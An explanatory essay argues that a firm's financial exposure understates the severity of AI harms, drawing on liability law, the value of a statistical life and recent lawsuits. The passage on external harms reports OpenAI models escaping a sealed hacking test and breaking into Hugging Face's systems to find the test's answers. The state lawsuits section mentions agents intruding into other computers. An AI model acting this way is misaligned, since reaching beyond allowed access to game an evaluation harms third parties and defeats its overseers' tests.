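# Why financial exposure is a misleading proxy for the severity of AI harms

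## What financial exposure measures and what it leaves out

Financial exposure is the money that a particular party may have to pay or lose because of a harm. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes the harm, that party is usually the system's developer, the business customer that deployed it, or an insurer of either. Firms already need to estimate exposure for contracts, budgets and insurance, so the figure is often available when someone has to decide which AI harms are worst. But it measures only what the payer stands to lose. If the people harmed never make the developer pay, their loss adds nothing to the developer's exposure, however large that loss is.

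Harm is damage or loss that has happened to someone or something. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which generally nobody can observe directly. A broken arm or a lost income is tangible, and people can often put a sum on it. Psychological harm and unequal treatment are intangible. Both kinds occurred in one of the framework's cases, in which the Dutch Tax Authority used a risk prediction system and wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on child care benefits. Many households fell into debt, which can be totaled. The system also counted a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so the accusations fell disproportionately on immigrant families, and that unequal treatment has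 no obvious price.

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $50,000, though the $50 million loss is a thousand times as severe.

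People confuse risk with harm. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) points to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe may never hurt anyone. Exposure figures can also mix the two. If a firm has already multiplied its figure by a probability, a low number could mean a mild harm or a terrible but unlikely one. To compare severity, one has to divide the figure by that probability.

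Two more terms describe who bears a harm and how widely it is spread. An external harm falls on people who are not party to the deal between the AI provider and its customer. A diffuse harm is small for each person or interaction but may be large in total. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. The pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber struck and killed in Arizona in 2018, another case that Hoffmann and Frase discuss, suffered an external harm that was not diffuse. If a product overcharges each of its customers by a few dollars, the harm is diffuse but not external.

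### Five sums of money

At least five sums can be called "the cost" of a failure: a firm's exposure, insured loss, reported loss, direct economic loss and social cost. Social cost is the whole loss to everyone, expressed in money whether or not anyone pays it. The other four are narrower, and the sums can differ greatly.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 is a useful case because several people tried to measure its damage. Ordinary security software failed, with no AI at fault, grounding planes and shutting businesses around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct economic loss to US Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Direct loss means lost revenue and increased expenses, as the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains. Parametrix, which models and insures cloud outages, expected cyber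 insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of that loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because companies had agreed to bear large losses themselves and their policies had low limits. In other estimates, which Gorelick (2024) reported for Fortune and Bloomberg, the vast majority of the damage was also uninsured.

The CrowdStrike outage exposed insurers to perhaps a billion dollars in losses and left their corporate customers with more than four billion. CrowdStrike's own exposure is different, and depends on its contracts and on who sues it. An exposure figure is therefore meaningful only if it specifies whose exposure it is. None of these sums measures the social cost. The $5.4 billion total leaves out losses to small firms, foreign companies and travelers who lost a day at an airport.

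Reported loss is the amount victims tell an authority they lost. The FBI counted AI-related scams for the first time in its report for 2025, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau warned these figures could be too low. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) that losses from AI-enabled fraud were $6.3 billion, after allowing for victims who never reported.

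How much to allow for unreported losses is uncertain. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) compares the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimated true cost of $119 billion. The Federal Trade Commission received reports of $12.5 billion in losses that year but thought fraud's cost to consumers could be as high as $195.9 billion (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). The estimates cover somewhat different crimes, and both depend on assumptions about victims who didn't report their losses. All of these figures measure victims' losses. If a scammer clones a voice with a commercial AI tool, the victim may lose their savings and the toolmaker may still have no financial exposure.

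### From harm to payment

A harm must go through several steps before it results in a payment. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) calls the early steps naming, blaming and claiming, terms that sociologists of law still use. Its example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Naming happened when they came to see this as an injury. Blaming happened when a worker held the employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible, and claiming happened when the worker asked for a remedy. According to the paper, only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most of the others drop out early, where court records don't show them. Kritzer extends the idea to lawsuits, which develop through a series of stages separated by barriers.

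For an AI harm the path has six steps. Someone must notice the harm, trace it to the AI system, have a legal claim, bring it, win, and collect the money. Each step passes on some share of the harm that reached it. In symbols:

Exposure = the smaller of A and H × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅ × s₆

H is the harm measured in money, each s is the share that remains after one step, and A is what the payer owns, including any insurance. The shares multiply, so the total shrinks quickly. If each of the six steps keeps 80%, about 26% of the harm becomes a payment. If each keeps half, less than 2% does.

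The cap comes from what economists of law call the judgment proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) observes that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, since they can lose only $30,000. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, of which the utility would pay at most $100 million.

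The formula makes two simplifications. First, it treats the shares as fractions of a harm spread across many people or claims. If there is only one lawsuit, the judgment should be capped at what the firm can pay before it is multiplied by the probability of losing. A 10% chance of a $1 billion judgment against a firm worth $50 million is an exposure of $5 million, but the formula would give $50 million because it applies the cap last. Second, the formula covers only compensation. Fines, refunds and lost customers also add to exposure, and a large enough fine can push exposure above the harm.

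Nobody has measured these shares well for AI harms, and the best-known figures for ordinary grievances are old. *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981) used a survey of about 1,000 households in each of five US federal court districts, which asked about problems that mostly involved at least $1,000. Among problems that had ended by the time of the interview, 71.8% had led to a claim, compared with 29.4% of discrimination problems. No agreement was reached in 32% of all claims and 58% of discrimination claims. Combining these rates, households got at least part of what they asked for in about 49% of all grievances and about 12% of discrimination grievances. The survey included only grievances in which people already knew of an injury and blamed somebody for it.

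With AI, the two steps that the survey skipped may be the hardest, because the party that would have to pay for a harm often also holds the evidence of it. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) notes that without reporting rules, developers have little incentive to disclose harms that could add to their legal or financial exposure.

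### An invented example

Suppose two developers each sell a faulty AI tool. Tool A miscalculates a business customer's orders and costs that customer $2 million. Companies use Tool B to set prices, and it makes ten million people who have never heard of it pay $5 too much each. If nobody else loses or gains anything, the social cost is $2 million for Tool A and $50 million for Tool B.

| Step | Tool A: share surviving | Tool A: amount left | Tool B: share surviving | Tool B: amount left |
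|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | – | $2,000,000 | – | $50,000,000 |
| Someone notices it | 100% | $2,000,000 | 20% | $10,000,000 |
| Traces it to the AI system | 100% | $2,000,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 |
| Has a legal claim | 80% | $1,600,000 | 50% | $500,000 |
| Brings the claim | 100% | $1,600,000 | 2% | $10,000 |
| Wins | 75% | $1,200,000 | 50% | $5,000 |
| Collects | 100% | $1,200,000 | 100% | $5,000 |

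Tool B does 25 times as much harm as Tool A, but its developer has 1/240 of the financial exposure. A manager who ranked the two faults by exposure would fix Tool A and might never look at Tool B.

The result depends on the shares in the table. If a class action, one lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected, brought every valid claim against Tool B's developer, exposure would rise to $250,000, still well below Tool A's. If a journalist also explained the fault publicly, so that everyone who noticed the overcharge could trace it, exposure would rise to $2.5 million and the two tools would be in the right order. That order requires at least 2.4% of the harm from Tool B to survive all six steps, compared with 0.01% in the table.

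### What makes a proxy good

A proxy is something people measure because the thing they care about is harder to measure. A good proxy for deciding which harms are worse ranks cases in the same order as their actual severity, even if it gets the amounts wrong. If financial exposure were always exactly 1% of social cost, it would greatly understate the damage but still rank harms correctly. The fact that exposure is usually much smaller than the harm is therefore not an objection to using it for ranking. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs the amounts, but the dispute over exposure as a measure of severity is about ranking.

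Ranking harms by financial exposure goes wrong when the share of harm that gets counted differs from one kind of harm to another. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that losses are roughly seven times the reported figure for both AI-enabled fraud and cryptocurrency fraud ($11.4 billion reported and $80.7 billion estimated for cryptocurrency). Multiplying every total by the same number doesn't change their order. If victims of AI fraud are less likely than victims of cryptocurrency fraud to report it, or less likely to know that AI was involved, the order could be wrong and the correction would not reveal it. The grievance survey gives some reason to expect such differences, since the share of people who recovered anything was four times as high for grievances in general as for discrimination.

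The cap causes a different problem, because it can assign the same exposure to losses of very different sizes. If Tool A's developer had total assets of $100 million and the shares in the table stayed the same, every loss above about $167 million would produce the same exposure. A $200 million failure and a $20 billion failure would both count as $100 million.

Exposure is a more reliable measure of severity when the cases are alike. If two outages hit similar business customers under similar contracts, exposure will probably leave out a similar share of the harm at each step, so the outage with the larger exposure is probably the worse one. Random errors would not matter much. The serious objection is that exposure consistently understates harms that are external, diffuse or larger than the payer's assets.

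People who study AI harm disagree about what to measure. Some use money as a common scale because it lets them compare unlike harms, though they can disagree about whether financial exposure is close enough to social cost to be a useful measure. Others grade several kinds of harm side by side, such as injury, loss of rights and financial loss, usually in a table of levels called a severity rubric. A third group focuses on catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, and defines it by a number of deaths or a very large loss. A fourth looks for lasting damage to society, such as a loss of public trust, which may build up without any single incident that anyone could assign a cost to.

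## The case for measuring severity in money

Economists, insurers and regulators have measured harm in money for decades, and they can do so without believing that money matters most. They argue that people with limited budgets must choose between different kinds of harm anyway, and that a common unit helps them choose well. Suppose an AI developer can afford one of two fixes this year. One would spare 40 people a serious injury, and the other would save customers $50 million in fraud losses. The developer can't decide between them just by listing injuries and fraud losses separately.

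Measuring both fraud and injuries in dollars also makes the trade-off between them explicit. A manager who chooses the fraud fix has to defend a dollar figure for a serious injury, and critics can challenge that figure. If the manager relies on judgment alone, they still make the trade-off, but outsiders can't check how they weighed fraud losses against injuries.

Prices can also change what firms do. An insurer that covers AI accidents has to estimate how frequent and how large claims will be. If it expects better testing to cut a developer's claims from $4 million a year to $2 million, it can lower the premium by up to $2 million, which gives the developer a reason to test even if it doesn't care about the people at risk. These estimates require good records, which barely exist for AI. Alfi and Cone (2026) report in *Mapping the unknown*, written for the consultancy Oxford Economics, that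 nobody knows the total cost of AI incidents because nobody tracks them consistently. Someone who favors measuring severity in money would take that as a reason to collect the data.

### Pricing deaths that nobody pays for

Death is the hard case for any scale in dollars. US regulators price it with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. DOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), from the US Department of Transportation, gives an example. If someone will pay $1,000 to cut their annual risk of dying by one in 10,000, their VSL is $10 million:

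VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death

If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying that year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million and, on average, one fewer of them would die. The $10 million is the total they would pay for small reductions in risk, not a price any of them has put on being killed.

Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk of death, but the answers often fail to rise in proportion to the risk reduction. The U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) relies instead on wage studies, which estimate how much extra employers must pay workers to take more dangerous jobs. It averaged nine of these studies, all using a federal census of fatal workplace injuries, and arrived at $9.1 million per statistical life in 2012 dollars. It adjusts the figure each year for prices and real incomes. DOT's *Departmental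 Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

To judge a proposed rule, an agency multiplies the number of deaths it should prevent by the value of a statistical life (VSL), as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025*, from the federal truck and bus safety regulator (FMCSA), uses the same value to price crashes. At $14.2 million per death, a rule that should prevent ten deaths has $142 million in benefits, whether or not the families would have sued. By the same arithmetic, if a chatbot's medical advice causes ten deaths a year, those deaths count as $142 million of social cost even if the developer pays nothing.

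The 2016 guidance values injuries as fractions of the VSL, from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. At the current VSL, a serious injury costs about $1.5 million. The 40 injuries in the developer's choice therefore cost about $60 million, compared with $50 million for the fraud, so the developer should fix the injuries first. The margin is small, though. Under the guidance, analysts should repeat their calculations with VSLs between $5.4 million and $13.4 million, a range set when the central figure was $9.6 million. At the low end of that range, the fraud would cost more than the injuries.

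In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a death at the victim's expected earnings, which gave the death of a retired person almost no value. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) now uses one value for everyone, whatever their age or income. Richer people will pay more for safety, so using a single value is partly a policy choice. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) says that an ideal value would reflect the type of risk and the preferences of the people affected, but that agencies rarely have the time or money to estimate one for each policy.

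### Making firms pay for the harm they cause

The VSL lets a regulator count a harm that nobody pays for. Law-and-economics scholars also want the firm that caused the harm to pay for it. A developer that bears the whole social cost of its accidents has a reason to keep spending on safety until another dollar of prevention saves less than a dollar of harm, so the government doesn't have to know which safeguards work. But this requires the developer's financial exposure to equal the social cost, and the six steps from harm to payment usually leave exposure much lower.

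The standard remedy is to raise damages in the cases that do succeed. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If a firm pays damages D with probability p, it expects to pay p × D. Setting that equal to the harm H gives the right award:

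D = H ÷ p

If one harm in twenty leads to payment, damages must be twenty times the harm for total payments to equal total harm. One-twentieth of that award compensates the victim, and the rest is punitive.

Suppose a faulty AI tool injures twenty people, who lose $100,000 each, and only one of them wins a lawsuit. The developer could have prevented all twenty injuries for $600,000. If it has to pay only ordinary damages of $100,000, leaving the fault in place is cheaper. The multiplier raises the damages to $2 million, the total loss to all twenty people, which makes the fix cheaper. If the fix had cost $3 million, the developer would choose to pay the damages, and on this theory that would be the right choice, because prevention would have cost more than the harm.

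US law doesn't work this way. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or outrageous conduct. Calandrillo (2012) finds this requirement unjustifiable on economic grounds, since a merely careless firm can escape liability too, but also warns against enormous awards based only on how offensive the conduct was. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards would be constitutional if punitive damages were ten or more times the compensation, but a one-in-twenty chance of payment calls for punitive damages of nineteen times the compensation.

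The multiplier also has to fit each kind of harm. In the invented example of the two faulty tools, 60% of the harm from Tool A became a payment, but only 0.01% of the harm from Tool B did. If a court multiplied both payments by twenty, Tool A would still look far worse. The right multipliers are about 1.7 for Tool A and 10,000 for Tool B, and a court would need to know how many overcharged people never noticed to find the second. A multiplier also can't help when nobody sues, because there is no award to multiply.

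### The states' suits against OpenAI

Public officials can sue even when victims don't. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also mention poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

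Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, said that state law allows a suit for "the whole group of Iowans who have been hurt" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). One office can then notice the harm, trace it and sue on everyone's behalf. This probably matters least for the deaths, since bereaved families have already sued, and more for harms such as misleading safety claims, where one person's loss would rarely justify a lawyer's fee. Private lawyers can also sue over some harms that are spread across many people. The day before the states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

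The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties and damages as well as changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Similar suits against Meta have produced large sums. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the model for these suits as New Mexico's case accusing Meta of falsely telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge added $567 million in other relief. In August 2026, Meta also agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and Texas followed on October 23, according to Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026).

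These cases show that public enforcement can greatly raise exposure, but not that it makes exposure match the harm. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, 100,000 violations could cost $1 billion, whether each one wasted ten dollars or led to a death. The eight states' claims also depend on whether OpenAI misled people, so a company that had openly disclosed the same dangers might owe much less.

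A newer Idaho law ties payment more closely to harm. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which takes effect in July 2027, the attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if they are greater. The payment can therefore rise with the harm, but only to the extent that the state can prove it.

### Catastrophes too large to pay for

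The judgment proof problem limits both remedies, since no multiplier or public enforcer can collect more than a company and its insurers have. In the magazine Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes of this kind, and proposes making developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can afford to compensate, but that came close to being much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk the developer took.

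The following numbers are invented. A developer releases a system that has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people in the United States. At $14.2 million each, the deaths would cost $14.2 trillion, so the expected harm is $1.42 billion. If there is an even chance that a near miss will reach court, punitive damages of $2.84 billion in that case would make the developer's expected payment equal to the expected harm.

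The VSL can be applied to a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths because the risk to each person is small. Spread over about 340 million Americans, it is about one in 3.4 million, and the VSL implies that each person would pay around $4 to remove it. The DOT's guidance says that a constant value is not appropriate for large risks, because people can't spend most of their income on safety, but this risk is well within the range that the method can handle. The sum leaves out anything a country would lose from a million people dying at once, beyond the deaths themselves.

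*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to combine these damages with strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove negligence. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his talk.

The proposal works only if near misses happen. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability does not work well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. In the invented example, if the chance of a near miss reaching court were one in 1,000 instead of one in two, the award would have to be $1.42 trillion, which would itself bankrupt most developers.

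Weil also concedes, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. He would therefore have courts set damages according to how closely the two risks move together. Courts would have to estimate both that relationship and the chance of catastrophe with very little evidence.

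Scholars disagree about how far to rely on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) responds to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Weil's own concession supports their view for catastrophes that come without warning.

### Whether lives and rights can have a price

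All of these methods assume that a sum of money can represent a death or an injustice. Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, reject that assumption in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that life and health are not goods for sale, so a price taken from another market misdescribes what people lose. The risk a worker accepts because they need a job may also differ from the risk they think, as a citizen, a government should allow. Harms that nobody has managed to price tend to count as zero in the analysis.

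Critics also distrust the wage studies. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that they tend to cover male-dominated blue-collar jobs. It also objects that the VSL lets the government avoid deciding for itself how much protection is worth paying for.

Defenders of monetary measures usually reply that nobody is pricing a life. The EPA says it uses what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Around 2010 the agency considered dropping the term "value of a statistical life" and quoting $7.90 per person for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk instead of $7.9 million per life. Heinzerling, then the EPA's policy chief, designed the change. It would have made the figure easier to understand, but the two numbers are arithmetically the same and would lead to the same decisions.

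Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, has a better reply, which is that refusing to put a price on a life still implies one. If an agency rejects a $100 million safeguard that would have prevented five deaths, it has treated preventing each death as worth less than $20 million. The Department of Transportation calls the figure at which a rule's benefits would equal its costs the "break-even" value of a statistical life. If the agency then spends $60 million per death prevented on another rule, it could have saved more people with the same money, but no one will notice without working out these figures.

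Sunstein is right that these choices have implied prices, but this doesn't mean willingness to pay is the right way to set them. Ackerman and Heinzerling could accept his point and still reject wage studies as the source of those prices.

The reply is also weaker for rights. Suppose a lender declines to spend $3 million on a fix that would stop its AI system from wrongly refusing loans to 10,000 people because of their ethnicity. It has valued preventing each refusal at less than $300. Knowing this is useful and might shame the lender into acting, but nobody can use a wage study to determine whether $300 is too low. Asking the applicants what they would pay for equal treatment doesn't help either, since people shouldn't have to buy a right. In the US, Executive Order 13563, issued in 2011, allows agencies doing cost-benefit analysis to describe fairness and human dignity in words when they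 can't quantify them.

### Social cost or exposure

At its strongest, the case for money supports measuring severity by full social cost. It supports ranking harms by what a developer stands to pay only where law and insurance make that exposure rise reliably with social cost. A death valued at $14.2 million under the VSL may cost the developer nothing. Polinsky and Shavell need a multiplier because ordinary damages leave exposure too low, and Weil wants payment in advance because exposure stops rising once a company is bankrupt. A company that ranks AI harms by its own exposure can't rely on the economists' argument until it has shown that exposure rises with social cost for the harms on its list.

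## The case that exposure misses the gravest harms

Critics say that financial exposure doesn't rise reliably with harm, and that it tends to understate the worst harms most. They can give four reasons. A harm may be spread across so many people that none of them finds it worth suing over. It may appear decades after the act that caused it. It may fall on people who have no right to sue, or damage something that nobody owns. And it may exceed what the responsible firm can pay. An AI-assisted pandemic could have several of these features at once, while a failure that ruins one customer's shipment has none.

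### Claims that cost more than they are worth

People sue when they expect to gain more than they spend. If V is the loss, p the chance of winning and C the cost of suing, a lawsuit makes sense only when:

p × V > C

Filing a civil case in a US federal court costs about $400 before lawyers' fees. With an even chance of winning, a person would need to have lost more than $800 to justify that fee. A company that loses $50 million will almost certainly go to court. But if the same loss is split equally among more than 62,500 people, each of whom would have to sue alone, none of them has a financial reason to file.

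Some people can't sue even if they are willing to pay. Federal courts hear cases only from people with standing, which requires a concrete injury. The leading recent case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011, a California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for someone on a US Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

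The Supreme Court ruled five to four that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could recover damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the majority held that a false label nobody else has read is not a concrete injury. The risk that TransUnion might send the alerts out later wasn't enough for damages either. TransUnion had made the same mistake about everyone in the class, but 77% of them could not recover damages for it.

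TransUnion's name matching was crude, but AI systems produce labels of the same kind in much larger numbers. Cofone notes in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy* that language models trained on online forums can learn to predict people's mental health traits or political views from how they write. If a company stores a wrong prediction but hasn't used it, the person it describes would probably have no claim for damages in federal court. The *Ramirez* majority has a point about severity, since an unread label does little damage to anyone. But a small risk for each of several million people can be a large expected harm, and after the ruling much of that harm adds nothing to the company's financial exposure. Some state courts have looser rules on standing, so some of these claims may survive there.

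Class actions are the usual answer when many people each lose a small amount, and they can work very well. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works. Few of the books' authors could have taken on the company alone. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not cover the whole sum.

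Most AI harms would be harder to bring as a class action than the case over the books Anthropic downloaded. Courts allow a class action for damages only if the questions that class members share outweigh the ones that differ. Anthropic had downloaded the books in much the same way, lists identified them, and US copyright law sets minimum damages, so nobody had to prove what each copy had cost its author. People who followed bad medical advice from a chatbot asked it different things and suffered different injuries. Many companies' terms of service also require customers to use individual arbitration instead of class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over a $30.22 charge, the Supreme Court stopped California from voiding such terms. Bystanders never agreed to any terms, so they can still join a class, but they are the people least likely to know what happened to them.

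Many class members never claim their money. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that in the median consumer settlement that required a claim, 9% of class members filed one. If the defendant pays only those who file, low filing rates reduce its exposure.

Class actions can even make a ranking of harms by financial exposure less accurate. They lead to large payments for harms that affect everyone in the same way, while equally large harms that vary from person to person still lead to almost none.

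### Harm that arrives late

In most US states, people have two or three years to sue over a personal injury. Courts often count from the date the victim discovers the injury, but some laws also set a final deadline that applies even if the victim hasn't discovered it by then. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, ends most claims ten years after a product goes on the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. Under that law, an injury that takes 30 years to appear creates no exposure for the manufacturer, however serious it is.

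Evidence can disappear much sooner, and sometimes it never existed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of these patients before the clinics adopted the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers suspected that the doctors had come to depend on the software. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, so changes in workload or patients may explain some of the drop. If the researchers are right, some patients will develop cancers that their doctor would once have prevented, and no record will connect those cancers with the software, which wasn't running during the examinations.

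Late harms also count for less because of discounting, the practice of valuing a future sum at what someone would need to set aside today to pay it:

Value today = future sum ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly rate of return and t is the number of years. At 5%, $1 billion of harm in 30 years counts as about $231 million today. A government that uses 2% would count the same harm as $552 million, while a company that expects a 10% return on its investments would count it as $57 million. A late harm can therefore look almost ten times as large in a public analysis as in the company's, even if the company is certain it will have to pay.

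Economists would say, correctly, that a sensible measure of social cost also discounts future harms, so discounting is not a defect of exposure. At 5%, $231 million invested today will grow to $1 billion in 30 years. But this justifies the smaller figure only if somebody actually invests the money for the victims. Discounting is also harder to accept for deaths, since at 5%, 432 deaths 30 years from now count the same as 100 deaths today. US agencies raise the value of a statistical life as incomes grow, but this reduces the discount only a little. If real incomes grow by 1% a year, a death 30 years from now counts as 0.31 of a death today instead of 0.23.

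Asbestos shows that financial exposure can eventually reflect a slow harm. Anyone ranking industrial dangers by exposure in 1950 would have put asbestos near the bottom. The law later adapted to a disease that takes decades to develop, and researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that by 2002 about 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims and businesses had spent about $70 billion on them. By then, though, the largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, had been through bankruptcy, and the trust that took over its debts was paying victims 5% of what their claims were worth.

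### People with no contract and goods with no owner

Unlike an outsider, a business customer can ask an AI developer for guarantees or buy from someone else. Outsiders can still sue in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongs between strangers. For example, a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car can sue its manufacturer without having a contract with it.

In one respect, an outsider may be better off than a customer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the customer's fees from the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A firm that pays $60,000 a year and loses $5 million because of the model could recover about 1% of its loss. The limit doesn't bind an outsider who never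 signed the terms.

Outsiders may be unable to sue for negligence when their losses are purely financial. In 2015 a leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not sue for negligence over their lost income, because the gas had injured nobody there and had not damaged their property. The judges worried that they would have no sensible way to limit such claims if they allowed them. If a faulty AI agent knocked out a payment network for a day, shops that lost sales might well face the same rule, and the developer might owe them nothing.

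Even a company with good lawyers can be in a weak position if it has no contract with the AI developer whose models harmed it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test of their hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test's answers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing to help defend the wider community, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed. This was a mild case because no customer data was affected. A small business would probably have struggled to find out who the intruder was.

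AI can damage things that nobody owns, such as trustworthy information. If convincing fakes become common enough, people have to check things they could once take for granted. If 100 million people each spent one extra minute a day checking, together they would lose about 608 million hours a year, worth $12 billion at $20 an hour. None of them could sue over a lost minute. Public nuisance law covers damage to shared goods, but a private person can usually sue under it only if they have suffered in a way that the general public has not. An attorney general could try to sue, but would have to identify whose fakes caused the lost time.

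Sharing personal data can also affect other people. Cofone points out that platforms learn about people who have never used them from the behavior of similar people who have. The non-users can't prevent this by refusing to share their own data, and they haven't signed anything that would let them object.

A prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company before it sells them shares, shows the difference between costs to the company and harms to outsiders. Anthropic filed one on October 26, 2026, and devoted 69,800 words, about 30% of it, to risks, according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. The prospectus lists job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power as possible costs to Anthropic. It even counts the company's own warnings about AI as a risk, because an opponent could use them in court. It mentions overreliance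 on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks, with examples such as a Kenyan content moderator who labeled disturbing material.

A prospectus is meant to cover investors' money, so leaving out harms to other people is poor evidence that a company doesn't care about them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti would like the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harms to everyone else. If a company whose charter requires it to consider outsiders needs a separate document to describe harms to them, the risk section of an ordinary prospectus is unlikely to be a good guide to how severe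 those harms are.

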